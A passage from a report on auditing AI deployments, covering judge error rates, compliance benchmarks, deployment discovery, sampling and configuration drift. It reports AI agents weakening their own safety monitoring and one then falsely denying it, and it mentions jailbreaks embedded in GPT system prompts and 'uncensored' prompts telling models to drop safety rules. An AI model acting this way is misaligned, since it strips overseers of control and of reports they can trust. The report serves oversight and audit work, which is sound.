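About 80 percent of the misused GPTs worked without any tools. One of them answered a question about crossing borders illegally because its system prompt, which Shen and colleagues extracted, contained a well-known jailbreak.

### What happened after the researchers reported the GPTs

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. By 25 September, 1,316 of them, or 73 percent, had disappeared from the store. The report was probably the main cause, because although some GPTs disappear every fortnight, this was by far the largest removal of misused GPTs in their data. They reported the other 247 misused GPTs in November.

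Rodriguez and colleagues had much less success. They emailed OpenAI detailed evidence. OpenAI replied five days later, expressing interest and asking them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone, including ones that offered sexual guidance for teenagers and help with malicious hacking.

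The kind of evidence may explain some of the difference. A reviewer at OpenAI could confirm many of Shen and colleagues' cases by reading a GPT's name and description. To confirm a behavioural failure, the reviewer would have to repeat the test or trust the researchers' judge. Removing a GPT would also achieve little if plain ChatGPT gave the same answers.

Shen and colleagues found five builders who made a new misused GPT after an old one was removed. One published "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" in May 2024, lost it around the end of July and published "Vortex GPT" on 3 August. The count includes only builders who reused the same account, so there may have been more.

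### How a judge's mistakes add up

Suppose a model judge wrongly flags 2.5 percent of acceptable answers, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that a product with five acceptable answers gets through without a false alarm is

0.975⁵ = 0.881

so the test would fail 11.9 percent of products that did nothing wrong. With ten prompts, the figure rises to 22.4 percent. Asking more questions finds more real violations, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

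The mistakes probably aren't independent in practice. A judge that misreads one polite answer from a product may misread the next in the same way. The more the mistakes cluster, the closer the share of wrongly failed products comes to 2.5 percent.

False alarms matter most where violations are rare. A false-alarm rate of only 1.5 percent per answer could produce the whole 7.4 percent for cybersecurity GPTs, even if none of them had broken a rule, but nowhere near the 98 percent for romance GPTs. An auditor could require two flagged answers before failing a product. This would cut wrongly failed products from 11.9 to 0.6 percent, but would miss products that break a rule just once. Having a person read the flagged answers is better if there are few enough to manage.

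The 2.5 percent error rate comes from a check of only 40 answers to direct prompts, in which Rodriguez and colleagues' judge agreed with one researcher's labels on 39. With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 13 percent. It is also unclear from the published averages whether the one mistake was a false alarm or a missed violation. If the judge wrongly flagged 13 percent of acceptable answers, about half of all products with no violations would fail a five-prompt test.

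Auditors can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes each kind. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it clears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the flagged cases are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

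Rearranging this gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To correct the measured share of violating products, an auditor needs error rates for whole products, not for single answers. Suppose the five-prompt test catches every violating product and clears 88.1 percent of clean ones. The measured share for all 782 GPTs, 58.7 percent, then corrects to (0.587 + 0.881 − 1) / 0.881, or about 53 percent. The same calculation for cybersecurity GPTs gives minus 5 percent, which is impossible. Either the judge made fewer false alarms on those GPTs than the example assumes, or their measured share was low by chance. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of product.

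The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60 percent each, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of five points in the corrected result. The judge's error rates are themselves estimates from a human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected result and a way to build the labelled sample that narrows the interval.

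When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If 0.27 percent of 755,297 GPTs are misused and a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it produces about 7,500 false alarms and catches at most 2,051 real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations in general. It adds that error rates measured on a convenient set of test examples can be wrong if the judge is less accurate on risky or widely seen content.

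A low count of violations can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling live transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge is almost no evidence that a product is safe.

### Testing against any written policy

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote the criteria for their three rules by hand, which is too slow for an auditor who wants to test products against a whole law or code of conduct. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) built a set of measures that can start from any written policy. They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including the EU's AI Act, rules for financial firms and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models.

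Three models then voted on whether an AI assistant could obey or break each obligation in a single response or tool call. Only 489 obligations passed. The pass rate was 68 percent for the AI companies' specifications and 25 percent for the financial conduct rules. Much of the law governs how companies design systems and keep records, which nobody can test by talking to a chatbot.

For each remaining rule, a model wrote four probes: a direct request, the same issue within a scenario, a borderline case and a request that applies pressure. Every system then received the same set. A judge scored each answer 0 if it complied, 0.5 if it was marginal and 1 if it broke the rule. Rules that the document states as "must" have a weight of 5, and those it states as "should" have a weight of 1.5. The compliance score is

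score = 1 − (sum of weight × average violation) / (sum of weights)

Suppose a policy has one "must" rule, which a product breaks on one probe in four, and one "should" rule, which it breaks on every probe. The score is 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 1) / 6.5, or about 0.58. As with the scores for filter settings, good results on some rules can offset bad ones on others, so an auditor still needs the result for each rule.

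The reported failure rate also depends on whether an audit counts probes or rules. GPT-4o broke the strictest rules in OpenAI's own specification on 36 percent of probes, but it broke 71 percent of those rules at least once.

Rhodes and Singer also measured how much the results depend on the judge. They had two other companies' models re-score stored answers, and one system's score varied by as much as 0.22 between the three judges, but the ranking barely changed. An auditor could therefore use such scores to decide which products look worst, but shouldn't fail a product for scoring 0.68 when the pass mark is 0.70.

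Extracting rules from a policy automatically can make a system look less compliant than it is. A person who checked 56 extracted rules found 95 percent faithful to the text, but some had lost their exceptions, so a system that correctly used an exception would be marked as violating the rule. Refusals can inflate the score, because it leaves out probes that a system declines to engage with. A product could raise its score by refusing hard questions, so Rhodes and Singer report refusals separately. They tested models rather than finished products, and a deployer's system prompt and filters could change the results in either direction.

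### Combined rules, long conversations and tools

Real requests often involve several rules at once. A customer with diabetes might ask a restaurant's chatbot which lunch would be best. The chatbot is allowed to describe the dishes but not to give personal medical advice, so it should answer only part of the question. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, generated 900 requests of this kind for 30 invented companies. In a comparison of five models, error rates were 2 to 4 percent when they tested each rule separately and 16 to 49 percent when one request combined the rules.

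The researchers also sent 30 combined requests to each of three public chatbots run by the cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots failed 44 of the 90 tests. The researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble, so this doesn't mean that residents get a wrong answer half the time. Some failures involved withholding information that the rules allow, which is bad service but not necessarily dangerous.

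To make judging easier, Liu and colleagues listed what the answer to each request should include and avoid. Their judge agreed with human labels on 80.5 percent of 200 answers when given this list, compared with 56.5 percent when given the full set of company policies instead. Even with the list, it missed 30.4 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of good answers. If those rates hold for all nine models in the main test, the standard correction raises the models' combined error rate from 33 percent to about 44 percent.

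Longer conversations expose other failures. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,100 company rules, such as a ban on editing students' essays. With the rules in the system prompt, the models broke them in fewer than 4 percent of answers to single questions. Adding a few harmless questions before the forbidden one made little difference for most models. But when an attacking model planned its approach and adapted to each reply, the models broke between 25 and 84 percent of the rules.

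These rates aren't directly comparable, because the attacker had five strategies per rule and up to seven turns for each, giving the judge as many as 35 answers to score. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of those answers, independently, a model that never broke a rule would appear to break about 30 percent of them. The judge flagged only 0.2 percent of GPT-4o's answers to single questions, so its false-alarm rate on easy cases was low, but it agreed only moderately with human reviewers on the hard conversations. Some of the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

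Agents can break a rule without writing anything objectionable, for example by charging a customer's card before the customer confirms. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small auditor model to find such failures by talking to a simulated flight-booking agent as a customer would. The agent had 8 tools and 20 rules. During training, the auditor earned full credit the first time it triggered a given violation in a conversation, half the second time and nothing after that, which encouraged it to look for different violations. It also lost credit for messages that didn't sound like a customer's.

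The trained auditor triggered violations of 55 percent of the rules, compared with 5 percent for a fixed set of test conversations. Fixed conversations can't adapt when the agent asks for a date or offers a different flight, so they may never reach the step where the agent would break a rule. The result comes from one simulated airline, and the researchers could detect violations because their software recorded the agent's tool calls. An outside auditor might see only a confirmation message and would need the deployer's logs to learn what the agent did and in what order.

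Testing a real agent can also do damage, because a successful probe might book a seat or cancel a customer's order. Liu and colleagues' guidelines for live tests rule out transactions and irreversible actions, and allow made-up accounts only where the operator permits them. An auditor who needs to test those actions should ask the deployer for a copy of the product that isn't connected to real customers or payments.

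### Tests that outsiders can't run or can't trust

Some tests break the provider's rules. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that automating their use of the ChatGPT website violated OpenAI's terms of service, but argue that no permitted method existed and that the public benefit justified the work. They kept within the message limits and decided to share their automation code only with researchers whose identity and purpose they had checked. An auditor unwilling to take that risk would need the platform's permission or a legal right of access.

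Probing some rules also means requesting material that providers' policies prohibit, so Rhodes and Singer left out 88 of their 489 testable rules. They expect this lowered measured compliance, because leading models obey the omitted rules most reliably. A model may not obey them as reliably once a deployer has fine-tuned away its refusals or switched off its filters. The product's most dangerous failures could then involve rules that outside testers aren't allowed to probe, so the provider or another authorised tester has to test those rules.

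A deployer can also treat testers differently from customers. If its software recognises an auditor's account, or a run of similar questions about forbidden subjects, it can switch to a stricter system prompt until the test is over. This would be harder in the GPT Store, where builders can't read users' conversations, although a builder's external API could still receive parts of them. A deployer that runs its own website sees every message and could switch prompts easily.

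Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by using ordinary accounts, spacing out their questions and mixing them with normal requests. They can also send the same probes from one account the deployer knows about and several it doesn't. If the product repeatedly refuses the probes from the known account but complies with them from the others, the auditor has found both the violation and evidence that someone tried to hide it.

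## Finding deployments and choosing which to examine

To run any of these tests, an auditor needs a list of AI deployments. Nobody has a complete one, so the auditor has to build a list from several sources. The auditor then has to choose which deployments to examine, because the list will usually be too long to test in full.

### Building the list

A provider or hosting platform can start with its customer accounts, but an account doesn't always correspond to one product. A web agency may run chatbots for 20 clients from one account, and a bank may use several accounts for a single product. Some customers also resell access. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic removed accounts that did this without permission. People who bought from those resellers wouldn't have been on Anthropic's customer list.

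App stores let outsiders search but may not offer a full list, so Shen and colleagues had to collect GPTs by searching for thousands of common words.

Outsiders can also search public code. Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. They linked these fields to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. They found 12,523 projects written mainly in Python, kept the 173 that used a popular library for running AI models, and examined each by hand. In 45 projects, a model's output directly drove a decision or recommendation, and in 36 of those nobody had to approve it. One project sent a vehicle's sensor data to a model and applied the throttle and brake commands that came back.

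Of the 45 projects, 25 appeared to use a model against its terms. Fourteen used OpenAI's GPT models, whose terms forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Five used Google's Gemini models, and these cases are less clear because Google's terms against relying on the service for medical, legal or financial advice are closer to a warning than a ban. Twenty of the 45 projects only make recommendations, which Arshid and colleagues accept may not always count as automated decisions.

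The rate of 25 in 45 doesn't apply to deployers in general, because the researchers chose risky fields and their library requirement probably excluded many products that only call a provider's model over the internet. Some of the projects may also be student work that nobody uses. Reading code is more useful for finding individual cases, because it can reveal whether a person reviews the model's decisions, which a tester chatting with the product might never learn.

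### Scanning the internet for model servers

Self-hosted models may not appear in any of these places, but scanning software can find some of them by contacting internet addresses one after another and recording which ones respond like a model server. Many of the servers it finds run Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no built-in password protection. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, but a standard way of installing it on servers opens it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same.

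Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for exposed Ollama servers every day for a year. They found 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 were live on the last day, 13 February 2026. About 26 percent of the addresses appeared in only one daily scan, and the median address appeared in five. Each day about 6 percent of the servers disappeared and a similar number of new ones appeared. An auditor who picked addresses at random from the full list on the last day would have reached a live server about one time in ten.

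Published counts of exposed servers can be misleading. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines on the internet, and had found 320,102 public services built with 15 common tools by 20 April 2025. Of these, 155,423 ran Ollama. Five days later, Xu and colleagues counted 16,821 live Ollama servers, the highest daily count in their year of data. The two teams identified servers in different ways, and FOFA's index may also have included many servers that were already offline. The 320,102 services also include 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool, so not all of them run a model.

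Finding a server doesn't reveal who runs it. Xu and colleagues looked up the name registered for each address and found one for only 43 percent. Only about half of those names pointed back to the same address. Many of the names identify only a hosting company. However, ten hosting companies accounted for 47 percent of the year's observations, so they could pass warnings to many owners an auditor can't identify.

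Scans also give a distorted picture of self-hosting because they detect a hobbyist's exposed laptop but miss a company that runs an open-weight model behind its own website and protects the server properly. The auditor may have to find the company's product the same way its customers do.

### How many deployments to test at random

An auditor with a reasonably complete list can draw deployments from it at random. If a share *p* of them is dangerously permissive, the chance that one random draw misses is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

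n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1 percent of deployments are dangerous, n = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the auditor needs to sample 299. The size of the list barely matters once it is large, and 299 would be enough for five million deployments. In the running example, with 50 dangerous deployments among 5,000, about 290 are enough. The number is lower because the auditor never draws the same deployment twice, so each safe one drawn makes the next draw slightly more likely to find a dangerous one.

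The formula holds only if the test always detects a dangerous deployment. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, the chance of detecting one on each draw falls from 0.01 to 0.006, and the auditor needs to test 498 deployments instead of 299.

| Share of deployments that are dangerous | Sample needed if the test catches every one | Sample needed if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
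| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

Testing each deployment twice is a less efficient remedy. If the two tests fail independently, together they catch 84 percent of dangerous deployments, so the auditor needs a sample of 356 deployments, or 712 tests. Testing more deployments once each takes only 498 tests. Repeating tests makes sense mainly when gaining access to each new product is expensive.

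If the test also wrongly fails 1 percent of safe deployments, a sample of 498 will produce about five false alarms and three real cases on average.

Suppose instead that the auditor tests 299 deployments and finds none that are dangerous. With a perfect test, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all deployments are dangerous. With a test that catches only 60 percent of dangerous deployments, that limit rises to about 1.7 percent, or 83 deployments in a population of 5,000.

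The sample is also a poor way to find dangerous deployments and get them fixed. Even with a perfect test, an auditor who tests 290 of the 5,000 will find on average about three of the 50 dangerous ones, and the other 47 will stay in use.

An auditor who wants to measure how common a setting is needs a different calculation. Hou and colleagues tested a random sample of services in each category, large enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The standard formula gives 384 of the 155,423 Ollama services but 188 of the 365 Ray Serve services. Sampling each category separately keeps the largest one from making up most of the sample.

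### Putting the riskiest deployments first

A purely random sample gives a recipe finder the same chance of selection as a children's toy. An auditor can usually find more of the dangerous deployments with the same number of tests by first testing those that are more likely to fail or would do more harm if they did.

The users' age and the product's subject are obvious factors in choosing which deployments to examine. A product for children needs stricter settings than one for security researchers, and a bad answer about medicine can do more damage than one about films. Judging either factor requires knowing what the product is for, which the deployer may have described vaguely or dishonestly. A store's age rating, the product's advertising and a quick look at the product can help auditors check the description.

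Reach matters because a failure in a popular product can harm more people. Popular products may not be more likely to fail, since Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no connection between a GPT's popularity and whether it passed their tests.

Unsafe settings can do more harm when a model has tools, because tools let it act. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found that 48 percent of 175,108 Ollama hosts advertised support for calling tools. About 5,000 hosts were highly capable and had an average uptime of 87 percent. An auditor could sensibly start with these, although a model can support tools without its owner having connected any. The auditor should also consider what each tool can do, since a weather lookup is less dangerous than access to customers' accounts. Complexity is a weaker reason to examine a product first,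 because the evidence linking it to errors comes from Wool's work on firewalls rather than AI products.

Suppose the auditor uses these factors to put 500 of the 5,000 deployments in a high-risk group, and that this group contains 30 of the 50 dangerous ones. The other 4,500 deployments contain the remaining 20. With a perfect test and enough money for 300 tests, the auditor could expect these results:

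| How the auditor uses 300 tests | Dangerous deployments found, on average |
|---|---|
| All drawn at random from the full list | 3 |
| All from the high-risk group | 18 |
| 240 from the high-risk group, 60 from the rest | About 15 |

Testing only the high-risk group finds the largest number of dangerous deployments, but it misses the 20 outside the group. One of them might be a toy whose maker registered it as a storytelling app. Sixty random tests outside the group have about a one in four chance of finding at least one of those 20. If the auditor tests another 60 at random each month, the chance reaches 96 percent within a year.

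The random tests also show whether the risk factors predict faults. An auditor who looks only at high-risk products will find faults only in those products, and may take this as proof that the factors are right. Deployers who learn the factors may also change how they describe their products to avoid selection, but this doesn't lower their chance of being picked at random.

Auditors should be careful when they publish results from a mixed sample. In the third plan, about 5 percent of the tests find a dangerous deployment, although only 1 percent of all deployments are dangerous. To estimate the overall share, the auditor has to weight each group's failure rate by the group's size:

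(500 × 6% + 4,500 × 0.44%) / 5,000 = 1%

With only 60 tests in the larger group, the estimate will be rough. If one of the 60 failed, the auditor would estimate that the group contained 75 dangerous deployments, and if none failed, the estimate would be zero.

### Comparing deployments with their peers

An auditor can choose which deployments to examine by comparing each one's settings with those of similar deployments and picking the ones that differ. The auditor can do this even if nobody has written down what the settings should be.

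Wang, Platt and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure*, used this idea to repair Windows PCs. When a program stopped working, PeerPressure recorded which settings the program had read and looked up the same settings on other machines. It then estimated the probability that each setting was at fault:

probability = (N + c) / (N + ct + cm(t − 1))

*N* is the number of other machines, *m* is how many of them have the same value as the faulty machine, *t* is the number of settings under suspicion, and *c* is the number of different values the setting can take. The formula assumes exactly one suspected setting is at fault.

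Suppose a program reads 100 settings and we compare the faulty machine with 87 others. For one setting, the other 87 all have the same value and the faulty machine has a different one. That makes two values in total, so the probability is (87 + 2) / (87 + 200) = 31 percent. Another setting has 65 possible values, and the faulty machine's value again matches none of the others. Its probability is only (87 + 65) / (87 + 6,500) = 2.3 percent, because machines often differ on that setting.

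Wang and colleagues tested PeerPressure on 20 real faults, using a database of settings from 87 PCs. It ranked the true cause first for 12 of the faults, often out of more than a thousand suspected settings.

PeerPressure started from a program that somebody knew was broken. An auditor usually has no such symptom, but Self-Starter, a tool for finding mistakes in network routers, works without one. *Finding Network Misconfigurations by Automatic Template Inference* (Kakarla, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool lines up the rules of similar routers and works out a common template, with blanks for details that are expected to differ, such as local addresses. It puts routers that don't fit the template into separate groups, and smaller groups are more suspicious.

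At one university, Self-Starter compared a list of access rules on 106 routers, two for each building. The rules on 88 routers fitted one template, while 16 fitted a second and two fitted a third. The university's engineers confirmed that the rules in both smaller groups were wrong. An exact comparison would have been useless because every building has its own addresses, so it would have split the routers into 53 groups of two.

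The results from a large cloud company were more mixed:

| Network and type of rule | Outliers investigated | Real problems |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentres, access lists and route policies | 630 | 630 |
| Network between regions, route policies | 33 | 33 |
| Network between regions, lists of address ranges | 138 | 7 |

All 630 datacentre outliers came from planned updates that hadn't yet reached every router. The company's own software would have corrected them eventually, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. The 33 faulty route policies were new discoveries, and some came from errors in the scripts the company used to manage its routers.

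The 131 false alarms show that peer comparison can make a justified exception look suspicious. The operators expected those lists to differ from router to router. Among AI products, a crisis line that loosens its self-harm filter for prompts would also stand out if most other deployments keep the default.

Choosing closer peers helps avoid false alarms. Kakarla and colleagues got many when they first grouped the routers between regions by function. An operator told them within minutes that the groups were too broad, so they divided the groups further by location and by how each router connected to other networks, which left only about five routers per group. An auditor could likewise compare crisis lines only with other crisis lines, but there may be too few for their agreement to mean much.

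The opposite failure occurs when everyone copies the same bad template, which then looks normal. PeerPressure couldn't help with one of the 20 faults it was tested on because only two machines in the database had the program, and both had the same wrong setting. SentinelLABS found at least 201 Ollama hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to drop its safety rules. An auditor who compared those hosts only with one another would see nothing unusual.

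Peer comparison can flag the safest product. If 50 toy makers keep Microsoft's default threshold of Medium and one chooses Low, which is stricter, that one is the outlier. Auditors can avoid this by flagging only settings looser than their peers'. They should also check the most common configuration in each group against a written minimum, since a fault there affects the most products.

Rare values within a template are harder to judge. Kakarla and colleagues tried flagging them in the cloud company's networks, but nearly all the ones they investigated were harmless. Diffy, a later tool described by Kakarla, Yan and Beckett (2024), learns from examples which values are unusual. During development, it caught a wrong timer value of a kind that had caused an outage before.

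### What block rates and complaints can reveal

An auditor with access to records of use can also look for products whose guardrails act unusually often or unusually rarely. The block rate is the share of requests that a filter stops. It depends on both how many harmful requests users make and how many of those the filter catches. Two invented products, each with 10,000 requests, have the same block rate:

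| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 |
| Share the filter catches | 90% | 9% |
| Requests blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful requests that get past the filter | 1 | 91 |

A low block rate can therefore mean that users rarely ask for harmful content, that the filter misses most of it, that the filter reports what it detects without blocking it, or that none of its categories covers the product's main danger. If the filter checks only answers, the rate may also be low because the model refuses harmful requests itself. A low rate shows that the filter obstructs few users, but the product may still be unsafe. The auditor can tell A from B by sending each filter 100 harmful prompts, since A's should block about 90 and B's about nine.

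A filter's results can vary considerably by subject. Tamkin and colleagues grouped conversations by topic and compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate rating by a Claude model. The classifiers flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group requesting an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The unflagged conversations weren't necessarily all failures, because some may have been acceptable and Claude may have refused others. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

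A high flag rate can be just as misleading, because a careers service or games company could have one without doing anything wrong. The same classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, apparently because CVs contain many personal details. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and programming questions about security.

An auditor should read refusal rates with the same caution. A companion app that almost never refuses is worth examining if similar apps refuse regularly, but its users may ask for different things.

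Complaints can point to harm that no filter detects, such as a diet coach that encourages a teenager to fast. But they are a biased sample, because people have more reason to complain when they can't get an answer than when they get a harmful one they wanted. Children may not know that they can complain or whom to tell. An auditor should follow up serious complaints but shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

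### Summarising conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them all. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar summaries. Another model gives each group a title and description. For ordinary research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any whose descriptions still contain private information.

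Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reproduced the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Clio can find misuse that isn't visible in any one conversation. It revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play.

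These investigations used a version of Clio with weaker privacy protections. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts. Anthropic says the research version never analyses a specific customer's behaviour, so it can't identify a dangerous deployer. The safety version covers some traffic from businesses that buy access directly, but it excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

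Clio is also poor at finding rare behaviour, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If a provider sampled one conversation in every thousand, a small product with 500 conversations would have at most a 50% chance of appearing in the sample. To find dangerous deployments, a provider with 5,000 deployers could instead sample 100 conversations from each. Analysing those 500,000 conversations would cost about $244 at Clio's 2024 rate. If a product gives one dangerous answer in ten thousand, the sample would probably still miss it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

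Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun letting outsiders use it. In a pilot in spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions, which Claude answered for each conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

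According to Anthropic (2026), a poorly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and these mistakes are hard to catch when auditors can read only summaries. The researchers in the pilot first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how people got around its safeguards. The affected categories made up less than 5 percent of each study, but an auditor of guardrails would especially want to see them.

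Summaries may also reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65 percent of the artificial conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They recommend formal privacy guarantees, which a similar system called Urania already offers. Until providers adopt such guarantees, they have good reason to limit which auditors can see the summaries.

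## Detecting drift

An audit describes a product on the day of the test. The deployer may rewrite the system prompt a week later, or the provider may update the model while the deployer's settings stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators who assess an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) tend to assume that it will keep serving the same model. An auditor needs a way to notice when that assumption has failed.

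### Four causes and how to look for each

| Cause of drift | Would a comparison of settings find it? | Would repeated probe prompts find it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer edits a setting | Yes, if the auditor can read that setting | Only if the edit affects the answers tested | Log of edits and approvals |
| The provider changes the model, a filter or a default | Usually not | Often | Provider's notices, tests for model changes |
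| The users or the purpose change | No | Not with the old prompts | Conversations, advertising, complaints |
| An AI agent alters a control | Yes, if the agent can't alter the comparison too | Sometimes | Logs that the agent can't edit |

The most direct way to catch a deployer's edit is to compare the live settings with an approved copy, much as cloud tools compare live settings with a template. When an auditor approves a product, software saves its system prompt, filter thresholds, tools, knowledge files and model version. It then checks the live product against that copy every day. A version record also shows who made each edit, when and why, which helps the auditor tell an approved change from drift.

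Auditors should always compare a deployer's current settings with the approved copy, not with yesterday's settings. Suppose a deployer on Microsoft Foundry moves the violence filter from Low to Medium in March and from Medium to High in June. Each edit is only one step, but together they take the filter from its strictest threshold to its loosest.

Agents are a newer cause of drift. In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A deployer that lets agents edit its code should therefore keep the approved copy, the comparison software and the logs where those agents have no write access.

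### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its instructions caused three public incidents.

According to PolitiFact, users discovered in February that someone had manipulated Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and gave the same explanation for a second incident in May.

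The May change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users noticed because Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change had skipped xAI's normal code review. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read them and see each edit.

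Over the first weekend of July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" in public replies, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the instruction that day. Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could read the suspect line, and The Decoder printed a screenshot of it.

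But xAI later blamed a different change. It said an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought back outdated instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

The independent AI researcher Simon Willison had guessed that lines in Grok's published prompts caused the problem. After xAI instead blamed text telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, Willison checked the public history and found that it had never contained that text. The published prompts may have led outsiders to a plausible but wrong explanation, but they also let Willison show that the record was incomplete. xAI was updating the record by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

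An auditor's approved copy can have the same gap. xAI traced the July change to code upstream of the chatbot, so a stored prompt file could have stayed the same while the model received different instructions. The auditor should compare the complete text that reaches the model, allowing for parts that may change with every request. In 2024, for example, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location.

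The July incident lasted only 16 hours, so a scheduled test could also have missed it. A daily test at a random hour would have had a two in three chance of falling within that window, and a weekly test about one in ten. A log of live prompts would still hold the evidence a month later. Grok's users raised the alarm quickly because many people read its public replies, but far fewer people would see the replies of a private chatbot with 300 customers.

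Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit alone could explain the July posts, since similar edits don't push other models into racism. If Bicking is right, the edit was dangerous only in combination with a permissive model, and an auditor who judged only the text would have underestimated the risk.

### The same instructions on a different model

Providers announce some changes, as AWS did with its new default for storage buckets. An auditor can keep a dated list of these notices and retest every product that depends on the changed model or filter. The notices won't cover how each deployer's own instructions will work after the change.

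*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses et al., 2026) found that the same policy text can have opposite effects on two models. Each model drafted response plans for 200 real security incidents from a financial-sector security team, choosing from five actions. Two of the actions, isolating a computer from the network and restoring it to service, needed approval. The researchers ran every incident once with the policy in the prompt and once without it, then counted the plans that broke a rule.

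| Model | Plans with a violation, no policy in the prompt | Plans with a violation, policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The policy made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less compliant. The large rise in Claude's violations was probably not due to chance, because three reruns of all 200 incidents gave overall violation rates within half a percentage point of each other. A rule about restoring computers may have caused the rise by drawing the model's attention to restoring them, since 431 of the 466 violations across both models were unapproved restorations.

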